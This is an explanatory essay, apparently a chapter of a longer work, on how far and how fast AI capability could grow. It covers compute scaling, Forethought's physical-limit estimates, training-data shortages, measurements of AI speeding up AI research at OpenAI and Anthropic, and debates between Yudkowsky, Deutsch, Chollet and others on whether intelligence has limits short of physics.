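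The other possibility is that capability rises in proportion to effective compute. It would then become ten times greater every year and ten billion times greater in a decade.

How far AI can improve before resources run short depends on which scale we use, because real measurements fit different patterns. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth per year. If effective compute grew tenfold per year over the same period, the horizon grew roughly with the square root of compute, so a hundredfold increase in compute made the horizon about ten times longer. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best models gained points at a fairly steady rate for long periods, which is closer to the logarithmic pattern.

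Even if models improve only with the logarithm of compute, the total work AI does can grow much faster, because companies can run ten times as many copies of a model with ten times the compute.

Growth could also speed up if AI helps to improve AI. Suppose effective compute doubles in a year, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would fit into two years, so effective compute would in theory become infinite. Genewein and colleagues point out that this kind of growth normally slows long before that point and forms an S-shaped curve. How far AI could get before the curve flattens depends partly on how much room for improvement is left.

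### Estimating the room for improvement

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) describes three feedback loops in which AI could help build better AI, and estimates how much each could increase effective compute.

| Feedback loop | What AI would improve | Room left, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Training algorithms, training data, and how models use compute while answering | About 12 |
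| Chip technology | The design of chips and of the machines that make them | About 6 |
| Chip production | The number of chips, with AI and robots building them | About 5 using energy captured on Earth, or 14 using all the Sun's energy |

The software estimate starts from the human brain. Forethought assumes that a lifetime of human learning takes about 10^24 operations and that training GPT-6, which did not yet exist, would take 10^29. If the operations were equally useful, GPT-6 would learn 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, so software could improve by at least five orders of magnitude. Forethought adds another four to ten because software could learn more efficiently than the brain. People spend little of their lives in focused study, for example, and evolution had to work within biological constraints. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

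The figure for GPT-6 is the weakest part of this calculation. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations. If we use 10^26 instead, the gap to the brain is only two orders of magnitude, and the total is 6 to 12. Either better algorithms have already used up some of the room for improvement, or the original estimate was too high.

For chip technology, Forethought compares the number of operations that chips perform per joule with the maximum under Landauer's limit. It assumes that an operation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, which allows 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Chips in early 2025 performed about 10^13, so the gap is 6.5 orders of magnitude. Current kinds of chip could improve by only about two orders of magnitude, while reversible computing could improve efficiency by more than 6.5.

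The chip production estimate depends on energy. AI chips used between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity at the time, and Forethought thinks this share could grow a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the economy's total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would give AI 300,000 times as much energy, or a little over five orders of magnitude. Solar panels in space could provide up to a billion times more.

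Forethought presents these estimates as a rough research note and is less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. The estimates leave out human constraints such as regulation. Progress could also slow long before reaching a physical limit if each improvement is harder to find than the last. On the other hand, Forethought thinks the limits for software and chip technology might be higher than its figures.

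### How long would ten orders of magnitude last?

Ten orders of magnitude would last ten years at one per year, but only three years and four months at three per year.

Forethought's estimates leave room for a decade of growth at the slower rate. Over ten years, the factors used by Genewein and colleagues would add up to 4.8 orders of magnitude from algorithms, 1.8 from hardware and 4.0 from spending, all within those estimates. The figure for algorithms is also below the lower software range of 6 to 12 orders of magnitude. Money would run short before physical room did, unless AI made the economy grow much faster than it does now.

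Growing by three orders of magnitude per year for a decade would require 30 orders of magnitude in total, but the three loops provide only about 23 with the energy available on Earth. Software would reach its limit sooner, because factories and power stations take years to build and software would have to supply most of the growth in the meantime. If hardware and spending kept growing at their present rates, they would supply about 0.6 orders of magnitude per year, and software would have to supply the other 2.4. Software would then use up its 12 orders of magnitude in five years, after which growth would fall to less than fourfold per year.

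### Running short of text

Training data could run short much earlier. Demand for training text is growing faster than people write useful new text, and Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers could run out this decade. AI can produce unlimited text, but if developers simply train each model on the previous one's output, the models may stop improving or get worse.

Developers can avoid this by selecting the best output. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a mathematics problem on each attempt. In 20 independent attempts, it has an 88% chance of solving it at least once. If a computer can check the answers, the developer can train the next model on the correct ones, which are much better than the first model's typical work. AlphaZero improved at chess and Go in a similar way, by searching for moves better than its first guess and learning from them. Models can also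 gather data by acting in simulated environments, and developers can run more of these as they get more compute.

Genewein and colleagues therefore expect the shortage of text to slow progress rather than stop it. This is plausible for programming and mathematics but less clear for work that nobody can check automatically or simulate well.

### Energy, chips and money

Larger models require more chips, electricity and sites for data centres. More efficient chips and algorithms reduce the resources needed for a given result, and income from AI can pay for new construction. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. All three rates exceed the 2.5-fold growth in hardware spending.

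Much of this acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share of total revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold per year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the overall growth rate rose as Anthropic's share increased, without either company having to grow faster. This effect will end once Anthropic makes up most of the revenue, and total growth will then depend on how long Anthropic can keep growing tenfold per year. Revenue also has to cover the cost of running models for customers before it can pay for larger ones.

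Buying more chips doesn't always produce a proportional gain, because chips can sit idle until data arrives from memory or from other chips. If a program spends 40% of its time on arithmetic and 60% on moving data, chips with twice the arithmetic speed make it only 25% faster. Genewein and colleagues think this could cause diminishing returns unless engineers develop new kinds of hardware or faster connections.

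### Eighteen times the researchers

Research tends to get harder as a field matures. The economists Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. One reason, according to OpenAI (2026), is that each new generation of researchers has more to learn before it can contribute anything new.

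Genewein and colleagues argue that digital researchers could make up for this. Training a scientist takes years, but a company that has an AI researcher can copy it. The company could run about 20 times as many copies within hours by taking computing power from other work, or within weeks by installing new hardware. If effective compute grows tenfold per year, it could run 18 times as many copies after about 15 months. Without growth in spending, this would take just under two years. The semiconductor industry took more than four decades to increase its research staff 18-fold.

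There is some evidence that companies can move computing power this quickly. In August, OpenAI restricted some of its training work on GPT-6 Astra for security reasons. Within a week, training work on other models had grown enough to offset about 85% of the drop.

But researchers also need to run experiments, and experiments in AI research use the same chips as the digital researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress is proportional to:

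labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Suppose a laboratory uses 5% of its chips to run digital researchers and 95% for experiments. Running 18 times as many researchers would take 90% of the chips and leave 10% for experiments. By this formula, software progress would be only 1.8 times as fast, even if we ignore the human staff. The best division, with 55% of the chips for researchers, would make it 2.7 times as fast. To get the full 18-fold gain, the laboratory would need 18 times as many chips for experiments as well.

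Better researchers could get more from each experiment, which would change the formula. But some experiments have to be large, because a method that works on small models may fail on big ones. Designing better chips also requires factories and physical tests, which more copies of a digital researcher can't speed up much.

### AI's part in AI research

In a report of 18 November, OpenAI measured how much of this work AI can already do. Its agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour tasks unaided, double the share in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed over the same period, so some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

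Researchers also ran far more agents, and the average researcher's agents worked a combined 5.7 eight-hour days per day, an elevenfold increase. This measures activity rather than results, and the researchers OpenAI interviewed still complained about the agents' judgement. They said people came up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

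Anthropic instead measures how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. Claude counts as leading a task if it does most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, although the calculation partly relies on Claude's own ratings.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much faster models are improving, which neither figure measures. METR's staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast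 in the later period, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends on the method. Other reasonable analysis choices gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. On that estimate, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached these conclusions.

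### Why double the progress takes more than double the research

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. The argument has three steps:

1. Progress comes from both algorithms and training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to supply all of the acceleration. With the growth factors used by Genewein and colleagues, algorithms would have to improve 3.2 times as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
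2. Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two are equally important and the amount of compute stays the same, progress rises with the square root of labour. Making it two to three times as fast therefore takes a four- to ninefold increase in labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the increase has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that it is now about tenfold.

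This is equivalent to each researcher doing ten days' work in one day, which is worth more than hiring ten times as many people because large teams lose time to coordination. Anthropic's staff informally estimate a twelvefold gain. Kwa (2026) gives a lower figure. He started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, and concluded that coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree. His figure is a minimum and describes the spring of 2026, so it doesn't rule out Cotra's.

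Tadepalli objects to the assumption that compute for experiments stayed the same. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to give them more chips. Suppose labour and experiment compute both triple. In the formula above, labour contributes a factor of 1.83 and compute a factor of 1.64, which together make software progress three times as fast. Without the extra compute, labour would have to increase more than sevenfold to have the same effect. Allowing for the extra compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. This doesn't contradict METR's conclusion about training compute, because companies test new ideas on separate compute.

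Cotra warns that if better AI keeps speeding up AI research, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But by her square-root rule, another tenfold increase in labour would make algorithmic progress only about three times as fast unless compute for experiments also grew. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important constraint as AI removes others, and expects researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate. In the six months to July, a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully.

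Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, among other material.

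## Are the laws of physics the only bound on intelligence?

Shortages of compute, money and research effort can slow AI down, but they may not set a permanent ceiling. One common view is that only the laws of physics do. That view combines three claims:

1. Physics permits minds far more capable than ours.
2. Some process that people or machines could really carry out would produce such minds.
3. Such minds could do nearly anything that physics permits.

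Each claim could be true even if the next one is false. For example, physics permits a spacecraft to travel at half the speed of light, but nobody knows how to build one that fast, and even that spacecraft could not reach another galaxy within a human lifetime.

### How far are brains from the limits?

In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website for their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that physics permits much better minds. Their main example is speed. A transistor can switch billions of times per second, while they put the fastest neurons at about a hundred spikes (electrical pulses) per second. If a machine needed 1,000 transistor switches, one after another, to do the work of one spike, then at a billion switches per second it would do the work of a million spikes per second, 10,000 times the neuron's rate.

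Some neurons fire several hundred times per second, which would lower the estimated speedup from 10,000 times to a few thousand. The figure of 1,000 switches is a guess, and it leaves out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if that computation took well over 1,000 switches in series. Even if the total were 100,000, the machine would still be 100 times faster. Signal delay doesn't rule out a speedup of 10,000 times, because the ten milliseconds between a neuron's spikes would become one microsecond, about the time light takes to cross a 300-metre data centre.

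The brain's energy efficiency is more disputed. The post *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* quotes Yudkowsky's 2021 estimate that the brain is about six orders of magnitude from thermodynamic limits. One of his reasons is that the brain has to pump thousands of ions back across each stretch of nerve fibre before that stretch can fire again. Takahashi's rough figures for the brain also imply a gap of nearly six orders of magnitude.

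The brain's efficiency matters less than it seems, because a machine can use more power. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains. By the same rough figures, a B200 chip needs about 220 times as much energy per operation as the brain, so the data centre could still perform as many operations as more than 200,000 brains. These calculations are strong evidence that physics permits minds far more intelligent than ours, but they don't show what program such a mind would run.

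Yudkowsky and Soares add that a strong advantage in only one or two areas could be decisive, and cite the Spanish conquistadors as an example. Smallpox and local allies also helped the conquistadors a great deal. In any case, defeating rivals requires being better than they are, which is much easier than being able to do everything that physics permits.

### Is everything achievable with the right knowledge?

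The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, makes a much larger claim about what minds can achieve. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that every physical transformation is either forbidden by the laws of nature or "achievable given the right knowledge". The newsletter *Travelling at the speed of light* quotes his reasoning, which has four steps:

1. Suppose the laws of nature allow some transformation, but no technology could ever achieve it, whatever anyone knew.
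2. That permanent failure would be a regularity in nature, and people could test it.
3. Every regularity in nature has an explanation.
4. The explanation would be a law of nature or a consequence of one, so the laws of nature would forbid the transformation after all.

Step 3 is an assumption, though many scientists would accept it. The larger problem is that the conclusion assumes the right knowledge is available. Suppose the panel of 310 switches locks a safe, which opens at only one setting and gives no clue after a wrong one. Someone who knows the setting can open the safe in about five minutes, at one switch per second, but even Bremermann's Earth-sized computer could not try every setting. Opening the safe is achievable given the right knowledge, but intelligence can't supply that knowledge unless there is another way to find the setting, such as asking the owner.

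Deutsch thinks people can keep creating knowledge. In Horgan's *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, he says that only the laws of physics impose obstacles they can't overcome. But he doesn't expect machines to surpass us, because he thinks people are already "universal explainers", able to understand anything that anyone can explain.

The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond us, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch answers with one argument about hardware and another about concepts. On hardware, he says a brain can run any program with enough time and memory, so our only limits are speed and memory, and we could add computers to match any other being. On concepts, *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes a book passage in which he compares truths that only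 superhumans could understand to an appeal to the supernatural. He concludes that people and AGIs have the same range.

### Does it follow that machines can only be faster?

Being able to run any program is different from being able to understand anything. One commenter in that discussion points out that a person with unlimited paper and time could calculate an enormous mathematical function by hand without understanding the result. Another suggests that when someone relies on pencil and paper, the understanding may belong to the person and the paper together.

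Suppose the shortest explanation of some phenomenon has ten million steps that all depend on each other. Reading it at ten seconds per step, eight hours a day, would take nine and a half years, and the reader would forget the beginning long before reaching the end. An unaided person could not understand such an explanation, even though there would be nothing supernatural about it.

Deutsch would reply that the reader can add memory. Patel doubts that anyone can easily do this to a human brain. Even if they can, a person with enough added hardware to hold ten million steps in mind would be very different from people today. Deutsch's argument implies that people could keep up with machines by becoming more like them, but not that they could keep up as they are now.

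Some evidence supports Deutsch's view. Asia Times reports that after an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem, the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to help him understand the solution. Deutsch himself presents it only as a guess that every AI would be a general-purpose explainer, and he accepts that other levels of universality are conceivable.

### Would speed and memory be a small difference?

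If Deutsch is right, and a machine thinks exactly as well as a person but 10,000 times faster, it would complete a 40-year research career in 35 hours. Thirty copies would do 300,000 person-years of thinking in one year, as much as the 30,000 experts in the earlier illustration of ASI would do in a decade.

Genewein and colleagues list other advantages that grow with computing power. A digital mind can take in several books in seconds, keep far more in working memory, move to better hardware, and copy itself exactly, including everything it has learned. The copies can share what each learns. These advantages are compatible with Deutsch's view that people are universal explainers, so someone who accepts that view can still expect ASI. However, the thirty copies would need more than thinking time to outperform the experts, because they might all overlook the same idea and their experiments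 would not run 10,000 times faster.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) adapts Vinge's example of the dog, arguing that faster thinking would probably not let it play chess. Yampolskiy answers that nobody has tried giving a dog thousands of years of training, and that it might learn to play a decent game, though he acknowledges that this is speculation. But Walsh's objection is weak against a fast machine with human-quality thinking, because people developed science when they had centuries to think.

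### Does intelligence depend on culture and surroundings?

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles, doubts that any feasible process could produce minds far more intelligent than ours. In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", he argued that intelligence is always part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. Yudkowsky replied in detail in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

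Chollet's most abstract argument is that general intelligence does not exist. He relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. Yudkowsky's answer is that most of those problems have no pattern to find, while the real world is full of patterns. He uses a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives this probability of heads:

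(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

After 1,000 heads in a row, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 1,001/1,002, or 99.9%, that the next flip is heads. A method that treats every sequence of heads and tails as equally likely still gives 50%. If the coin is fair, the rule soon settles near 50% and predicts almost as well as that method. A person is more general still, and would notice strict alternation between heads and tails, which the rule misses. Some methods are therefore more general than others in our world, regardless of how they compare on average across all imaginable worlds.

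The neuroscientist Erik Hoel supports Kelly's point about trade-offs in The Intrinsic Perspective, arguing that no single organism could be hardier than a tardigrade, multiply faster than bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. A reader replied that trade-offs haven't stopped humans from being better than lizards at solving a huge variety of problems, and that software, unlike a body, can reorganise itself for each task.

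Chollet also points out that children who grow up without human culture don't develop normal human abilities. Yudkowsky replies with the example of AlphaGo Zero, which became far better than any human at Go after three days of playing against itself, without using any of the games people had recorded over centuries. This shows that a machine doesn't always need human culture to surpass people. But Go has exact rules that a computer can simulate perfectly, and nobody has a comparable simulator for medicine or economics.

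A third argument is that if intelligence were what mattered, people with extremely high IQs would have extraordinary power, and they don't. Yudkowsky responds that human brains are all very similar. Einstein's was not a hundred times larger than average or 10,000 times faster. We can't learn the limits of intelligence from the differences between people, just as the cleverest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket did not show that humans couldn't.

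Chollet argues more convincingly that improving one part of a system leaves the other parts as bottlenecks. Yudkowsky partly agrees. He suggests that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster but their computers didn't improve, progress might be only 50 times as fast. The formula for software progress that Tadepalli used gives a similar answer, since 1,000^0.55 is about 45. Progress could still be very fast despite such a serious bottleneck, since a decade of research would take about ten weeks at 50 times the usual speed.

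### Could the limit be close to us?

Walsh expects AI to exceed human intelligence, and in 2016 he thought this would take only 30 or 40 years. He doubts that runaway growth in intelligence will follow. He argues that complex systems may have limits of their own, and gives the example of Dunbar's number, an estimate based on primate brain and group sizes that a person can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. Walsh sees no reason to think that human intelligence is near a limit, or that any limit is far above it.

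Yampolskiy replies that the limits may be too far away to reach in practice. That is possible, but he gives little evidence for it. Walsh's own example, Dunbar's number, gives Yampolskiy better support. It comes from the correlation between larger brains and larger social groups in primates, which suggests that more hardware would raise the limit.

In The Technium, Kelly asks why people assume that intelligence can expand forever when temperature, speed and every other physical quantity seem to be finite, and what evidence there is that we are not already at the maximum. A reader of Hoel's essay gives a good answer to the first question. The speed of light is a limit, but machines can still be very fast by human standards. The best sprinters reach about 12 metres per second and an airliner about 250, while light travels at 300 million. On the second question, machines now play chess and Go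 better than any person, which is direct evidence that the maximum is above us on at least those tasks.

Intelligence might also level off without reaching a hard limit. Like Chalmers, Walsh considers improvements that halve each time, so their total stays limited. Yampolskiy points out that shrinking gains don't always add up to a limited total. If the gains are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total eventually exceeds any number. But the total takes 12,367 steps to pass 10 and about 272 million to pass 20, so unlimited progress can still slow almost to a stop.

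*Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that the human range of IQ, about 90 points, corresponds to roughly two orders of magnitude of effective training compute, so each order of magnitude would add about 45 points. An IQ of 3,000, which some people have imagined for a superintelligence, would require 64 orders of magnitude more effective training compute than the average person. Forethought's estimates of the room for improvement add up to about 23 orders of magnitude with the energy available on Earth and 32 with all the Sun's energy, so the post is probably right that 3,000 is out of reach. But 23 orders of magnitude would still add about 1,000 points. IQ has no clear meaning at that level, because the tests compare people with other people, but the calculation illustrates that a system can get far past the human range even if returns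 diminish from the start.

### Can AI form new concepts?

Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, has proposed a limit that depends on how AI systems learn. Today's models learn mainly from text, which is already expressed in human concepts. His "abstraction barrier" hypothesis is that such models can recombine those concepts but can't form fundamentally new ones from raw observations. If it holds, a single system might stay near the AGI level except in speed and memory. Genewein and colleagues think large groups of such systems might still become an ASI.

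They illustrate the idea with a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only scientific knowledge from before Newton. This model seems very unlikely to work out general relativity without the concepts of calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism, but no person could have done so either. In the 228 years between Newton publishing his theory of gravity in 1687 and Einstein completing his in 1915, many people made observations and invented mathematics. A fair comparison would give the machines the same amount of time, along with telescopes and other instruments for making observations.

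Lerchner's philosophical argument is mainly about consciousness, not intelligence. His *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) argues that computers can simulate consciousness but not have it, because physical processes count as symbols only when a conscious being, a "mapmaker", divides continuous physics into meaningful states. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) also takes machine consciousness to be his main target. Even if he is right about consciousness, a machine without experiences might still find a new way to describe its data that makes better predictions. Natural selection has no experiences, but it produced brains that form concepts. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) nevertheless takes the practical problem seriously, and cites Lerchner in explaining why it is hard for AI to create new basic concepts instead of using the ones it was given.

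The mathematics of 2026 partly tests whether training on human text is a barrier to going beyond human knowledge. Besides the Riemann hypothesis and the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Genewein and colleagues mention a proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can become infinite when an outside force acts on the fluid, and a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than classical ones. These results rule out the strongest version of the barrier, that models trained on human text can only repeat or speed up what people already know.

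They don't rule out the version that Lerchner defends. Genewein and colleagues use a classification by the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who distinguishes three kinds of creativity:

- Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways.
- Exploratory creativity finds something new within an existing framework, such as an unexpected move in Go.
- Transformative creativity produces a new framework, as quantum theory did.

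Genewein and colleagues place most of AI's achievements so far in the first two groups. People posed the Riemann hypothesis in human concepts, and the rules for a correct proof existed before the AI started. Mathematics also requires no physical measurements, so success there is weak evidence about whether AI can form concepts from raw data.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a better test, which is whether an AI with only the information Einstein had could come up with general relativity. This would be hard to run because developers would have to remove every trace of later physics from the training data, leaving much less text. Until someone runs such a test, the weaker version of the barrier remains an open question. The barrier may also be temporary, since Genewein and colleagues suggest that systems could learn new concepts by interacting with the physical world.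 The systems' progress would then depend partly on how fast experiments run.

### Six kinds of limit

Genewein and colleagues reject the claim that an ASI could do almost anything, and list six kinds of limits on what it could do. The last column of the table is not part of their list.

| Kind of limit | Example | Is it a limit of physics? |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | Nothing travels faster than light | Yes |
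| Real time | Experiments that nobody can simulate accurately take as long as they take | Partly; better simulations would help |
| Physical manipulation | Some arrangements of matter are impossible, and building the others takes time and energy | Mostly |
| Ignorance | Measurements have finite precision, and some facts are unknown | Partly; better instruments would help |
| Complexity | Some problems take too many steps | No, although physics determines how long each step takes |
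| Logic | No program solves the halting problem | No |

Gödel's incompleteness theorem is another logical limit. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a set of axioms for arithmetic contains no contradictions, and a computer can check which statements are axioms, then some true statements about numbers cannot be proved from those axioms.

### Why logic is not physics

People discover the laws of physics by observation, and those laws could have been different, with light travelling twice as fast, for example. But whatever the laws were, no program could correctly predict the behaviour of another program that always does the opposite of what the first predicts.

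What machines can compute depends partly on physics, but changing the physics would not remove every limit. Suppose a computer could do its first step in one second, its second in half a second, its third in a quarter, and so on. It would finish infinitely many steps in two seconds, so it could run any ordinary program and report whether it ever stopped. Our physics doesn't seem to allow such a machine. Even in a universe that did, Turing's argument would still show that no machine of this kind could solve the halting problem for all machines of the same kind.

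Complexity limits also depend on both mathematics and physics. The safe has 2^310 settings in any universe, but the laws of physics determine how many a computer can try per second.

The "only physics" claim is false if it means that a mind could do anything that no physical law forbids. No law of physics explicitly forbids solving the halting problem, but no computer we know how to build can solve it. Deutsch (2012) offers a way to avoid this objection in *Constructor Theory*, which proposes to rewrite physics in terms of which transformations are possible and which are impossible. One of his aims is to make it a law of physics that nature is computable. A machine that solved the halting problem would then be physically impossible, so it would no longer be an exception to his division between what physical law forbids and what can be achieved.

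This defends the claim but makes it less informative, because "forbidden by physics" now covers every mathematical consequence of the laws, including those nobody has worked out. We could know all the fundamental laws and still not know whether a fast, exact method for the travelling salesman problem exists, because that depends on whether P equals NP.

### Could an ASI cure ageing?

Genewein and colleagues admit that their list does not easily settle whether an ASI could cure ageing. Physics permits a mammal to live much longer than we do, since bowhead whales can live for over 200 years, and none of the six limits obviously prevents people from doing the same. But we can't work out from the list how many experiments it would take to learn how, or how long those experiments would last. Kelly uses "thinkism" for the mistaken belief that more thinking is enough to solve such problems.

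A theorem could rule out a useful solution in advance only if it proved that the problem is hard to solve exactly and that no approximate solution is good enough. Few such results exist for practical problems. Genewein and colleagues suspect that for many problems, the only way to learn how well an approximation works is to find it and run it. A treatment that delayed ageing by 30 years would be only a partial cure, but it would be enormously valuable, and no known limit of physics or logic rules it out.
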